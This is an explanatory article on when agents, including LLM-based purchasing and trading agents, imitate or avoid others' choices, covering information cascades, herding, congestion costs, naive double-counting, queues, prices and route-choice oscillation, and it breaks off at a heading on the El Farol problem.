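# Imitation and anti-imitation among AI agents when others' choices change payoffs

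## What other agents' choices reveal and what they cost

An agent, which may be a person, a firm or a computer program, imitates when seeing others choose an option makes it more likely to choose that option, and anti-imitates when seeing this makes it less likely to do so. Since the early 1990s, economists have studied when each response makes sense, at first for human buyers and investors. The theory now also applies to AI agents. These are programs, mostly built on large language models (LLMs), that shop, trade or book services for their users, often alongside many similar programs in the same market.

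Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a trucking market in which fifty purchasing agents, each running a commercial LLM, chose among twenty carriers every day for thirty days. Each agent had one load a day, of 5 to 30 tons, and each carrier had a daily capacity of 27 to 70 tons. The agent ranked three carriers, and the load went to the first with room left. If none had room, the load wasn't shipped and its owner paid a penalty. In one version of the market, agents also saw a popularity score that counted each carrier's recent business. An agent that sees from this score that most of the others have been using the same carrier has a reason to use it too, because they may know that it is reliable, but also a reason to go elsewhere, because they have been filling its trucks.

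Purchasing agents outside such simulations already see signs of what others chose. In randomised trials, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that AI shopping agents favour products with more ratings, a rough count of earlier buyers. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that a "best-seller" claim can make an agent more likely to recommend a product, much as a price cut would. Sellers write those claims themselves, so an agent may be responding to popularity that the product does not have.

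### A cascade, step by step

In this example, an agent's choice gives others information but does not change their payoffs. Agents choose one after another between two options, A and B. One option is better, and at the start each is equally likely to be the better one. Each agent has private information, called a signal, about which option is better, and each signal is right with probability 2/3. Agents see all earlier choices but not the signals behind them. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) introduced a model of this kind. Agents who find the two options equally good follow their own signal, as in the later survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021).

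The first agent has only its own signal, so if it chooses A, everyone knows that its signal favoured A. The second agent chooses A if its signal also favours A. If its signal favours B, the two signals cancel and it chooses B under the tie rule. So if the second agent chooses A, everyone knows that its signal favoured A too.

The third agent has seen two agents choose A. Each signal for A doubles the odds that A is better, so two of them make the odds 4 to 1, a probability of 4/5. If the third agent's own signal favours B, the odds halve to 2 to 1, a probability of 2/3, so it still copies the others. It would also choose A if its signal favoured A, so the fourth agent learns nothing from its choice. The fourth agent has the same two informative choices to go on, so it also chooses A, as does every later agent.

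This is an information cascade, a run of choices in which agents act the same way whatever their private signals, so their choices reveal nothing new. In this example, the first two agents start a cascade with probability 5/9. If they disagree, their signals cancel and the next two agents begin afresh. On average, fewer than four agents use their own signals before a cascade begins, and the group never benefits from what the rest know. When signals are right with probability p, the group settles on the better option with probability p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). For p = 2/3 that is 4/5, so one group in five settles on the worse option.

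A different tie rule changes these numbers but not the pattern. In the 1992 version, a tied agent tosses a coin, so a second choice of A is weaker evidence for A. A third agent with a signal for B then gives A a probability of only 5/9, but it still copies. The share of populations that end up wrong rises to 2/7.

Observing one another makes agents more accurate on average but makes a mass failure far more likely. When a hundred agents choose without seeing one another, about 33 choose wrongly, and the chance that more than half do is below one in a thousand. If they instead watch one another under the tie rule used above, the average number of errors falls to about 20, but most populations are almost entirely right and one in five is almost entirely wrong.

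The other founding paper, Banerjee (1992), *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives a starker example. A hundred diners choose between two restaurants, and common knowledge slightly favours A, at 51 percent to 49. Ninety-nine diners have private signals for B, but the one whose signal favours A goes first. The second diner's signal cancels the first diner's, so she follows the common knowledge and goes to A. Everyone after her does the same. Had she followed her own signal, the third diner would have chosen B and so would the rest. Banerjee calls the harm she does to those behind her a "herd externality". The order of arrival is very unlucky, so the example shows how much information a group can waste but gives little indication of how often that happens.

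A herd is a run of agents who all choose the same option. The diners are in both a herd and a cascade, but either can occur without the other. If agents could read one another's signals, they would eventually all settle on the better option. That herd would involve no cascade, because each new signal would still add to the shared information. Where crowding lowers payoffs, a cascade can also occur without a herd, with agents alternating between options in a pattern that their signals do not affect. So a long run of identical choices does not by itself show that agents have stopped using their signals.

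Cascades are also easy to break, because the public evidence for A still amounts to two signals however many agents have joined. If one report in favour of B is published, and it is only as reliable as a single private signal, the odds in favour of A drop from 4:1 to 2:1. The next agent with a private signal for B is then back at a tie and follows its own signal.

### When choices change what an option pays

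In the truck market, an agent's choice affects more than what others believe. Economists speak of a payoff externality when one agent's choice affects what another agent earns from its own choice. An earlier version of the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues adds this to the cascade model with one extra term. Let d be the number of earlier agents who chose A minus the number who chose B. Then:

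- payoff from A = (1 if A is better, 0 if not) + εd
- payoff from B = (1 if B is better, 0 if not) − εd

When ε is positive, an option is worth more when more agents choose it, and the externality is a complementarity. Video formats are one example, since each new owner makes a format more useful to the others. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention Beta as a better technology that lost out this way. Driving on the right is another example, because it benefits a driver only if other drivers do it too.

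When ε is negative, the externality is congestion, meaning an option is worth less when more agents choose it. Eyster, Galeotti and colleagues (2014) note in *Congested Observational Learning* that as more people buy a product, its price may rise or its stock may run out. A queue is the plainest example for a shared resource, because everyone who joins makes the next arrival wait longer.

Even a tiny complementarity makes the cascade example worse. A second agent who sees one choice of A but has a signal for B is no longer indifferent, because A now has a slightly higher expected payoff. It copies the first agent, and so does everyone after it. All choices then depend on the first agent's signal, and the chance that the population settles on the worse option rises from 1/5 to 1/3. The herd is also harder to break up, because each agent who joins raises the payoff from joining. Congestion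 has the opposite effect. If it can lower A's payoff enough, someone will eventually choose B while still believing that A would be better without the congestion.

Agents may anti-imitate for two reasons, to avoid a crowd or to correct for double-counted information. The second reason applies even when there is plenty of room for everyone. Eyster and Rabin (2013), in *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful*, illustrate it with doctors who see what earlier doctors prescribed but not how the patients fared. Suppose two medicines were equally popular last year, but only one of them was already popular the year before. Many of last year's prescriptions for the old favourite were probably copies of earlier ones, so the newer medicine must owe more of its popularity to fresh evidence. A rational doctor therefore counts the earlier popularity against the old favourite. To an onlooker, this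 doctor seems to be doing the same thing as a shopper avoiding a queue, because both turn away from what others chose.

### Three sources of similar behaviour

Agents often make the same choice without copying anyone. They may all have reacted to the same public signal, such as a posted price or a published rating. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two firms use AI agents to screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive, and neither firm sees whom the other picks. If both agents read CVs, the same misleading CVs fool both, and 69 percent of each firm's hires are highly productive. If one agent reads CVs and the other reads reference letters, the figure is 73 percent.

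The agents may also be built alike. A monoculture is a population of agents that run the same model or very similar ones. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits the formal theory to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each firm that adopts it and still leave everyone worse off, because the firms' errors coincide. The word comes from farming, and Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* against assuming from that analogy that monoculture is bad. Still, agents on one base model can all fail on the same input. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) traces this to the system's specification, in contrast to conformity, which arises while agents interact.

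People who worry about AI herding often fail to distinguish these sources. Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned in 2023 of herding by actors who get "the same signal from a base model or data aggregator". Sharing a base model is a case of monoculture, while a shared data aggregator provides a public signal. Neither requires traders to see what other traders do.

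The truck market shows how hard the sources are to separate. On the first day, before the agents could observe one another, the most popular carrier drew between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. This was not a cascade in the sense used here, because no agent had seen another choose, although Ezaki and colleagues describe it as a cascade that is complete at the start. That leaves the shared list of carriers and the shared model as possible explanations. When the experimenters switched from OpenAI's GPT to Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, the same carrier was still the most popular. In the market they describe in most detail, it was the cheapest of the highly reliable established carriers. This suggests that the list explains much of the agreement. But the three models may also weigh price against reliability in similar ways, and all fifty agents used the same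 prompt template, so the experiment cannot show how much the list contributed.

The distinction matters because evidence about one source does not carry over to another. In the main experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, two subjects answered an open question, such as naming a city, without seeing each other's answers. When the task rewarded different answers, two copies of the same LLM still gave the same answer 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for pairs of people. This is good evidence of monoculture, but it doesn't show what those models would do if they could see the other's answer first. They might copy it or use it to choose a different one. Similarly, finding that cascades occur would not show that the agents were built alike, because the agents in the cascade example have fully independent signals and still make the same wrong choice. The remedies also differ, since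 hiding other agents' choices stops copying but does nothing about a shared model.

### Failing together

A correlated failure occurs when many agents make the same mistake or overload the same resource at the same time. Does observing other agents' choices make such failures more or less likely?

In the cascade example, observing others' choices took a mass error from almost impossible to one in five. But observation can also reduce overload. In the truck market, Ezaki and colleagues tried a version that displayed each carrier's remaining capacity, updated through the day as earlier agents used it up. This also shows agents what others have chosen, but as a reduction in what is left for them. The three most popular carriers' share of first choices fell from 0.46 to 0.29, and loads that nobody could carry almost disappeared. The popularity score, which presents past choices as a recommendation,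 had no clear effect in either direction. That null result is weak evidence about imitation, because there were only five runs and a carrier's reliability had no effect on whether it delivered, so the agents had nothing to gain by learning which carriers were good.

To isolate the effect of observation, an experiment has to compare the same agents with and without sight of one another's choices, keeping their models and public information the same. Counting how often agents agree is not enough, because agents can agree without observing each other. Two agents who never meet, each right 2/3 of the time on two-option questions, will agree on 5/9 of them because both are usually right. They will agree even more often if some questions are hard for everyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that agreement is excessive only relative to a stated baseline for what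 independent agents would do, and that researchers have to choose that baseline.

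## Theory of agents that choose one after another

The cascade example changes when crowding lowers payoffs. Suppose that choosing the better option adds 1 to an agent's payoff and that each earlier agent who chose the same option subtracts k. Everything else is unchanged, so signals are still right with probability 2/3. Let p be the probability an agent assigns to A being better, and let Δ be the number of earlier agents who chose A minus the number who chose B. A has the higher expected payoff when 2p − 1 > kΔ. The left side is A's expected advantage in quality, and the right side is the extra loss from crowding on A.

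Suppose the first two agents both chose A. If k is below 3/5, both must have had signals for A. (At a higher k, the second agent would have chosen B whatever its signal.) The third agent gives A a probability of 2/3 if its own signal favours B and 8/9 if it favours A, and it faces a Δ of 2. If k is below 1/6, it chooses A whatever its signal, as it would with no crowding. If k is between 1/6 and 7/18, it follows its signal. If k is above 7/18, it chooses B whatever its signal. The third agent's choice therefore reveals its signal only when congestion is moderate.

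At k = 1/4, agents follow their own signals until one option leads by four signals. Suppose that option is A. The public odds are 16 to 1 in its favour, but its four extra agents reduce its payoff relative to B by 1, the value of the whole prize, so the next agent chooses B even if its signal favours A. A now has only three extra agents, which reduce its relative payoff by 3/4. The following agent chooses A even with a signal for B, because it still gives A a probability of 8/9 of being correct, and the resulting expected advantage of 7/9 exceeds 3/4. A then has four extra agents again, so the next agent chooses B, and the choices keep alternating. None of these choices depends on a signal, so this is a cascade, but it is not a herd because the agents do not settle on one option.

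| Cost k per earlier agent | Lead in signals at which learning stops | Chance that the evidence then favours the worse option | What agents do from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1/5 | All choose the favoured option |
| 1/4 | 4 | 1/17 | Alternate |
| 1 or more | 2 | 1/5 | Alternate |

At k = 1/4, between ten and eleven agents use their own signals on average, compared with fewer than four without congestion, and the group ends up better informed. In the long run, half of all agents still use the worse option, even when the evidence points to the better one, but it is no longer possible for almost everybody to be wrong. When k is 1 or more, every second agent takes the emptier option, so only the other agents' choices can reveal anything, and the group learns no more than it did without congestion.

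### How much the group can learn

Eyster and colleagues prove general versions of these results. Their agents can have any kind of signal, as long as no single signal can make an agent almost certain. An option's payoff can depend on past choices in any way, as long as it falls as more agents choose that option. Learning is complete if public belief converges to the truth, and bounded if public belief always stays some distance from certainty.

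A herd on A is impossible if a long enough run of A choices would lower A's payoff by at least 1 relative to B's, since no belief about quality could make up for that. But ruling out herds doesn't guarantee that agents learn the truth, as the endless alternation at k = 1/4 shows. Whether they do depends on how much each additional agent lowers an option's payoff. At odds of 16 to 1 and k = 1/4, an agent with a signal for B still chooses A if A's crowd is larger than B's by up to 3.1, and an agent with a signal for A does so up to 3.8. An agent's choice would reveal its signal only if the difference in crowd size fell between those two numbers, which never happens because the difference moves in whole steps between three and four.

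If each new agent's effect on the cost shrinks toward zero, the cost can't keep jumping over that gap. It eventually lands inside, and some agent's choice depends on its signal. Eyster and colleagues show that learning is then complete, provided the cost can also grow large enough to break any herd. Most agents may still reveal nothing, as long as there is always a later agent who reveals something.

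These theorems give different results for two simple costs. The first, used in the example above, is k times the number of earlier agents who chose the same option. Each of those agents adds the same amount, so learning is bounded for every positive k, and the agents end up in a cascade without a herd. The second is k times the share of earlier agents who chose the same option. Once many agents have chosen, one more hardly changes the share, so learning is complete if k is at least 1. If k is below 1, the cost can never outweigh near-certainty about which option is better, so herds can last and learning is bounded.

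Oddly, shrinking the head-count cost k without removing it moves the long-run result further from the result at no cost. If signals are right with probability 2/3 and there is no congestion, public belief in either option can't rise above 0.8. Eyster and colleagues find that it must settle above 0.96 or below 0.04 at k = 0.1, and above 0.996 or below 0.004 at k = 0.01. When the cost is small, agents copy for a while, but the crowd keeps growing until it is worth leaving. Agents will put up with a very large crowd at A only if the public evidence for A is already strong.

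When k is smaller, agents copy for longer before a choice again depends on a signal. After two choices of A at k = 0.1, the third and fourth agents copy whatever their signals, and the fifth is the first whose signal decides its choice. At k = 0.01, thirty-two agents in a row copy before the crowd is large enough for the thirty-fifth agent's choice to reveal anything, so a group of thirty agents would never see the benefit. The theorems describe what happens in the limit, and the authors call this focus a weakness when k is small.

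It is hard to say whether congestion makes agents better off. When learning is complete under the share cost, the proportion of agents on the better option in the long run is (1 + k)/(2k). This proportion is one at k = 1, three quarters at k = 2, and falls toward one half as k grows, although by then every agent knows which option is better. Those on the worse option chose it to avoid the crowd, and in that sense they haven't made a mistake.

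Comparing total payoffs doesn't settle the matter either. An agent makes the same choices whether it loses k for each predecessor on its own option or gains k for each predecessor on the other one, so a model can match behaviour perfectly without showing whether crowding destroys value or only moves it. Congestion can do harm even when signals can be arbitrarily strong. With such signals, agents always learn the truth eventually if there is no congestion, but a large enough penalty for each predecessor on the same option keeps their learning bounded.

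### When matching pays

If agents receive a bonus of m, instead of a cost, for each earlier agent that chose the same option, the cascade starts at the second agent, as it does with any complementarity in this example.

A larger herd takes more contrary evidence to break. Suppose m = 0.01 and the herd is on A. Once 34 agents have joined, someone whose own signal favours B still chooses A, even after a published report that would break an ordinary cascade. Once 101 agents have joined, someone who knows for certain that B is better still chooses A. At that point the herd no longer depends on anyone being misinformed, so publishing better information would not end it. More generally, Eyster and colleagues note that if no signal can be arbitrarily strong, any taste for conformity leads to a herd with probability one.

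These agents care only about who came before them. Someone who joins a messaging service also cares who will join later, so early agents have a reason to influence later ones. *Social Learning with Payoff Complementarities* (Dasgupta, 2000) studies agents who learn from their predecessors while trying to coordinate with their successors. In some cases they imitate completely, and in others they keep using their private signals but become too optimistic about an action that others have already taken.

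When agents benefit from making the same choice as others, they may also all avoid moving first. Choi (1997), in *Herd Behavior, the "Penguin Effect," and the Suppression of Informational Diffusion*, considers technologies whose value becomes known only when somebody adopts them. The first adopter may be left as the only user if the technology disappoints and later users choose another. So users stay with what others already have, and nobody finds out whether the alternative was better. (Penguins are said to wait at the edge of the ice for another to test the water for predators.) Here the information is never produced, whereas agents in an ordinary cascade have information but fail to pass it on.

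### A wish to differ that makes agents match

In the models above, congestion weakens herding and complementarity strengthens it, but neither effect holds in general. *Herding driven by the desire to differ* (Heinsalu, 2019) gives conditions under which a preference for acting differently makes all but one agent more likely to match their predecessors.

The argument depends on signals differing in strength. Suppose that 90% of signals are weak and right with probability 2/3, while 10% are strong and right with probability 4/5. The first agent chooses A. The others can't tell whether its signal was weak or strong, so they average over both possibilities and put the odds for A at about 2.1 to 1.

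With no congestion, a second agent with a weak signal for B still leans very slightly toward A and copies the first agent. Only a strong signal for B would make it choose B. The third agent can therefore infer little more from the second agent's choice of A than that it had no strong signal for B, and the odds in favor of A rise only to about 2.3 to 1. If the third agent has a strong signal for B, it chooses B.

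Now suppose each agent's payoff falls by 0.05 times the share of its predecessors who made the same choice. This small penalty is enough to make a second agent with a weak signal for B switch to B. So if the second agent still chooses A, it must have a signal for A, and the odds for A rise to about 4.5 to 1. A third agent with a strong signal for B then chooses A too, and so does everyone after it. The penalty makes the second agent's choice of A stronger evidence for A, and for every later agent this extra evidence outweighs the penalty.

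With these numbers, the effect appears only if the cost is between roughly 0.03 and 0.06. A lower cost doesn't change what the second agent does, and with a higher one the third agent no longer imitates the earlier agents. Heinsalu argues that the result survives moderate changes to the signals and the cost, but accepts that arbitrarily strong signals or a strong enough wish to differ would stop the herding, and that over long histories herding may become as common without congestion as with it. The result is a counterexample and gives no reason to expect that congestion usually increases matching.

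Conversely, agents who like to conform need less evidence to agree, so their agreement reveals less. Heinsalu shows that a third agent with a strong signal may then follow that signal over two earlier choices that it would have followed if agents had no taste for conformity.

### Queues

A queue is evidence that a restaurant is good, but joining it means waiting. In the 2/3 example, if two people are waiting at restaurant A and nobody is at B, the odds are 4 to 1 that A is better. A newcomer with no signal of its own should join the queue if each person ahead reduces its payoff by less than 0.3. But if that reduction is small enough for a cascade to have started, ten people in line are no more evidence about the food than two were, and the wait is five times as long.

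Whether the queue can correct a mistake depends on what newcomers see. Eyster and colleagues compare two kinds of restaurant. In both, each waiting diner remains for the next period with some fixed probability, say one half. In one, diners leave by a back door, so a newcomer sees who went in but must guess how many remain. Even if every previous diner chose A, the expected length of the line there never exceeds two. A herd on A that began with two signals then survives forever if k is below 1/6.

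In the other kind, diners leave by the front door and newcomers see the actual line. Its average length is the same, but sometimes, by luck, nobody gets served for a while and the line grows long. With k = 0.1, a diner with a signal for B who finds four people waiting at A and nobody at B goes to B. Anyone who sees this learns something about the diner's signal. Such choices keep occurring, and as k becomes small, the group comes close to certainty. Current information about the load therefore helps agents avoid a wait and also lets others learn from those who go elsewhere.

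Often a newcomer sees how long a line is but not the order in which people chose. This makes inference much harder, because the same line could have formed in many ways. Eyster and colleagues point to queueing models of this kind by Debo and others, which characterise early choices but not what the group learns in the long run.

Diners can also give up and eat at home. If the harm from crowding never faded, they might all stay home and learning would stop. But if a restaurant empties while people avoid it, somebody eventually returns, and the result for when that harm is small still holds.

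### Prices

In a market, buying raises the price, so each buyer makes the same purchase less attractive to the next. *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) begins with a case in which this effect prevents herding completely. An asset is worth either 1 or 0, and before each trade a market-maker sets the price equal to the asset's expected value given all past trades.

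If each private signal is correct with probability 2/3, two purchases bring the price to 4/5. A third trader with a bad signal values the asset at 2/3 and sells, while one with a good signal values it at 8/9 and buys. In the basic cascade, an agent with the same bad signal would have copied the earlier agents. Here the price already reflects everything the earlier trades revealed, so a trader can gain only by acting on its private signal. Every trade is therefore informative, and the price converges to the true value.

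This result depends on the price moving by the full amount. Eyster and colleagues consider two products, one good and one worthless, that each sell for a fixed fraction of their expected value, as they might if sellers compete. For any fraction below one, a herd eventually forms. When products sell for less than 5/9 of their expected value, the herd in the 2/3 example starts at the third buyer, just as it does when they are free. At 90 percent, it starts only when one product leads by five revealed signals. The chance that buyers herd on the worthless product is then 1 in 33, compared with 1 in 5 when the products are free.

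If the price adjusts only after every N trades, the first trader in each block of N acts on its own signal, but the rest may fall into a temporary cascade at the old price. Everyone still learns the truth eventually, but an unlimited number of traders may make trades that reveal nothing about their signals along the way. If prices must be in whole pence, learning is bounded, because once opinion is nearly settled the price can't change by the tiny amounts needed to keep traders acting on their signals.

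Traders can herd even when the price is fully flexible if the asset has more than two possible values. Avery and Zemsky showed that herding arises when traders are uncertain in more than one dimension, for instance about whether anything has happened to change the asset's value. Park and Sabourian (2011), in *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*, worked out which signals lead to herding. Roughly, traders herd if their information makes extreme outcomes more likely than moderate ones, and act as contrarians if it makes moderate outcomes more likely.

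Suppose a share is worth 0, 50 or 100, each equally likely, so its price is 50. One trader learns that a court is about to rule on the company's main patent and that the company is slightly more likely to lose than win. The trader now assigns the three values probabilities of 50, 10 and 40 percent, and so values the share at 45 and would sell. But other traders buy first, which moves the public probabilities to 10, 40 and 50 percent and the price to 70. Combining the private information with this new public belief, the trader values the share at about 76 and buys.

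The purchases by others suggest that defeat in court is unlikely, and the trader knows that something big is coming, so the trader concludes that victory is likely. The market price still reflects the possibility that nothing much will happen, so it rises less than the trader's estimate does.

Another trader has information that points to an ordinary year, with probabilities of 20, 50 and 30 percent. This trader values the share at 55 and would buy at the opening price. After the same wave of buying, the trader's estimate rises to about 68, but the price is now 70, so the trader sells. Both traders saw the same purchases and reasoned correctly, yet they changed their minds in opposite directions. So a record of who bought after whom can't show on its own whether traders copied carelessly, because that depends on signals the record leaves out.

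### Anti-imitation when there is room for everyone

None of the agents described so far would turn away from a popular option if crowding did not lower payoffs and prices stayed fixed. This is because they choose one at a time and each sees every earlier choice. Eyster and Rabin show that under most other arrangements, rational agents must anti-imitate some of those they observe.

The smallest case has four agents. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each agent's action shows exactly how confident it is in A, as it would if agents announced their beliefs truthfully. Measure confidence in log odds, so that independent pieces of evidence add up. The first agent has only its signal, s₁, and its action is a₁ = s₁. The second and third agents both see the first but not each other, and each adds its own signal:

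- a₂ = a₁ + s₂
- a₃ = a₁ + s₃

The fourth agent sees all three actions and wants the sum of all four signals. If it adds a₂ and a₃, it counts the first agent's signal twice, so it has to subtract a₁ once:

- a₄ = a₂ + a₃ − a₁ + s₄

Holding the other two actions fixed, the more confident the first agent was in A, the less the fourth agent should believe in A.

The correction can reverse a unanimous opinion. Suppose the first agent puts the odds for A at 5 to 1 and the next two each put them at 2 to 1. All three favour A, but the second and third each started from 5 to 1 and came down to 2 to 1, so each must have had evidence against A. Adding log odds means multiplying odds, so a fourth agent with no signal of its own should multiply 2 by 2 and divide by 5. That gives odds of 4 to 5 for A, so B is slightly more likely to be better.

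Eyster and Rabin prove that, when agents can recover all the relevant information from what they see, anti-imitation occurs exactly when two agents observe the same earlier agent but not each other, and a later agent observes all three. This pattern is common. For example, if three agents act at once in each round and see all earlier rounds, it appears in the third round. Suppose all six agents in the first two rounds are 60 percent confident in A. Each second-round agent saw three opinions that together justified 77 percent confidence, so its own signal must have lowered its confidence to 60 percent. A third-round agent should therefore put the chance that A is better at only about one in four.

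A delay in observing others' trades creates the same pattern. In a market where each trader sees every earlier trade except the latest, a rational trader ignores about a third of its predecessors, imitates about a third and anti-imitates about a third.

The source can also be a published review. In another of Eyster and Rabin's examples, a tourist sees locals queueing outside a café and later discovers that the local newspaper gave it three stars. If the locals have read the review, the queue partly reflects it. When the review is better than the tourist would have guessed from the queue, it should lower the tourist's opinion of the café, because such praise should have made the locals keener than the queue suggests.

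The theorem also limits how much a rational agent can imitate. A rational agent that anti-imitates nobody can't imitate two agents who share a source. In the published version of the article, Eyster and Rabin state that a rational agent imitates at most one person on net within any connected group of agents. So it wouldn't give ten agents who have all read the same first opinion ten times the weight of one.

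Hiding the order of earlier choices can have a similar effect. In *The Wisdom of the Minority* (Callander and Hörner, 2009), some agents know the truth and others know nothing, and everyone sees only how many chose each option. An uninformed newcomer may then do best to follow the minority. Eyster and Rabin illustrate this with four diners in one restaurant and one in another, where the lone diner may well be a local who knows which restaurant is better.

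### Counting copies as evidence

These corrections are difficult because an agent has to know who saw whom. An agent that skips them treats copied choices as new evidence. Eyster and Rabin's earlier article *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (2010) describes the extreme case, in which each agent believes that every predecessor followed only a private signal.

In the basic cascade, this error does not affect choices at first. After ten choices of A, a rational agent knows that they reflect only two signals and puts the odds in favor of A at 4 to 1, while a naive agent puts them at 1,024 to 1, so both choose A. But a single published report that can break a rational cascade barely affects the naive agent.

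Naivety also removes the benefit of congestion. At k = 0.1, rational agents start to reveal their signals again when the crowd on A reaches four, and public belief in one of the options eventually passes 0.96. Naive agents are so sure of A by then that they keep joining it until its crowd is ten larger than B's. The next agent chooses B whatever its signal, and later agents alternate between the two. Their choices reveal only a two-signal lead, the same as in a cascade without congestion, and that lead favors the wrong option one time in five.

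Agents can be less naive than this and still become completely certain of the wrong answer. Eyster and Rabin prove that this happens with positive probability if no agent anti-imitates and, whenever an agent's last few predecessors all become more confident by some amount, the agent becomes more confident by somewhat more than that amount. It can happen even though some agents receive signals strong enough to ensure complete learning in a rational population. Agents count early signals more and more often. If each agent treats its two latest predecessors as independent, the third and fourth agents count the first two signals twice, the fifth and sixth count them four times, and later evidence never outweighs them. Agents can still become certain of the wrong answer if they give extra weight to their own signals.

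Rational and naive responses can diverge widely in Eyster and Rabin's example of doctors who see earlier prescriptions but not their results. A good medicine cures one patient in five and a bad one cures one in ten. One recovery doubles the odds that a medicine is good, and six failures roughly cancel that. The first doctor to stick with a medicine has probably seen a recovery, but later doctors may only be copying. So a rational doctor drops the medicine after six failures in a row, even when some 700 earlier doctors have stuck with it. A naive doctor, who treats each of those 700 choices as independent evidence of a recovery, would keep prescribing it after hundreds of failures.

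If doctors have few patients and good medicines are rare, naive doctors almost always settle permanently on a bad one. Eyster and Rabin suggest that a similar process may have kept doctors treating syphilis with mercury for about four hundred years, though they concede that mercury's true effect is hard to establish even now.

In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker found that a quarter of human participants made this error even when they chose one at a time, where the correct rule is just to add one's own signal to the previous person's answer.

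Naive agents can do worse when they see more of their predecessors' choices. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) examines agents who each see only some of their predecessors. Its theory predicts that when each agent sees a larger share, the group agrees sooner, whether or not it is right, and misleading early signals do more damage. Naive agents count the extra choices, whereas rational agents could use them to work out which choices were copies.

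## Theory of agents that choose at the same time

In the sequential models, congestion spread agents out because each newcomer saw the current crowds and could join the smaller one. When agents all respond at once, avoiding the larger crowd can bunch them together. Suppose 100 drivers choose between two identical routes every day, and each route gets slower as more drivers use it. Yesterday 60 took A and 40 took B. If the drivers on A reconsider one at a time, each seeing the current numbers, ten move to B and then nobody gains by moving. If all 60 decide overnight from yesterday's count, each has the same reason to switch, and the outcome depends on the fraction s who do.

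| Fraction of A's drivers who leave | Drivers on A the next day | Drivers on B the next day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 1/6 | 50 | 50 |
| 1/3 | 40 | 60 |
| 1/2 | 30 | 70 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 |

If one sixth of the drivers on A leave, the routes balance. If more than a third leave, the new imbalance is larger than the original one, and if all of them leave, A is empty. Each driver who leaves is anti-imitating, but when too many leave at once, they crowd the other route.

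If the same fraction s of the busier route's drivers leaves every day, the traffic almost never settles. Instead, the busier route ends up alternating daily, with 100/(2 − s) of the 100 drivers on it. That is about 67 drivers when half leave and 53 when a tenth do. For the traffic to settle, the fraction leaving has to shrink as the gap between the routes shrinks.

Hu (2009), in *Information Lags Induce Cycles in Congestion Games*, works out how gentle the response must be. (The paper began with a drive on a two-lane highway in Wisconsin, where each lane in turn became the slow one as drivers changed lanes.) In each period, a share θ of agents reconsiders on the basis of the previous period's numbers. An agent leaves its option with probability p(x) if a share x of the population was using it. The even split is stable only if

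θ[2p(½) + p′(½)] < 2,

where p′ measures how steeply the chance of leaving rises with crowding. Suppose agents who reconsider at an even split are equally likely to pick either option. If everyone reconsiders every period, an extra percentage point of crowding must then raise the chance of leaving by less than one point. If only half reconsider, the limit is three points. Beyond the limit, the population settles into a cycle that repeats every two periods.

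So the problem arises when many agents act on the same count before anyone updates it. *Incentivizing Stable Path Selection in Future Internet Architectures* (2020) reports the same for internet traffic, where agents with up-to-date costs always converge to a stable split, while agents with old information may oscillate. Giving each agent a slightly different version of the data may not prevent this. In *Using microsimulation feedback for trip adaptation for realistic traffic in Dallas*, the researchers randomly distorted travel times by up to 30 percent, separately for each simulated trip, but traffic still swung between similar routes until they re-routed fewer trips at a time.

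A driver who foresees the rush to B can stay on A. Hu calls such agents contrarians and finds that they stabilize the system by lowering the average response. But individual incentives undermine this stability. When most drivers respond weakly, yesterday's quieter route will probably be quiet today, so a driver gains by responding strongly, and the swings return as more drivers do so.

### Stable splits without assigned places

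In a congestion game, each agent's payoff depends on how many others use the same resources. Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, proved that every such game has at least one combination of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

The two-route example shows why. Suppose each driver's delay equals the number of drivers on the same route. For each route, we can add up the delays drivers would have met if they had joined one by one: 1 + 2 + 3 and so on. We then add the sums for the two routes. With 60 drivers on A and 40 on B, the total is 2,650. A driver who moves from A to B cuts their own delay from 60 to 41, and the total falls by the same 19. Every move that helps the mover lowers the total, so the moves must eventually stop, here at 50 drivers on each route and a total of 2,550.

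This argument applies only when one agent moves at a time. If all 60 drivers leave A at once, each expecting a delay of 41, they all face a delay of 100 and the total rises to 5,050. Ackermann, Fischer and colleagues (2008), in *Concurrent Imitation Dynamics in Congestion Games*, call this overshooting and show that it is worse where delays rise steeply. If one route has a constant delay and the other's delay grows as the d-th power of its number of users, agents who switch in proportion to the expected gain overshoot the balance by a factor of about d. Agents in their model discover routes only by observing another agent chosen at random, so if everyone on a route leaves at once, nobody can find it again.

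An agent can know that a stable split exists without knowing which side to take. There are about 10²⁹ ways to put 50 of the 100 drivers on each route, all equally stable. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) notes that when agents make such a choice only once, nothing in the game determines who takes the losing side. Agents who reason identically from the same facts will all take the same route unless they randomise. If each driver tosses a coin, the split is exactly even on 8 percent of days and 60 to 40 or more uneven on about 6 percent.

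Agents that meet repeatedly don't necessarily learn to take turns. In *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026), simple trial-and-error learners competed for a single prize over many rounds. They alternated less well than agents moving at random, even though a standard measure of how evenly they shared the rewards often exceeded 0.9.

### The El Farol problem

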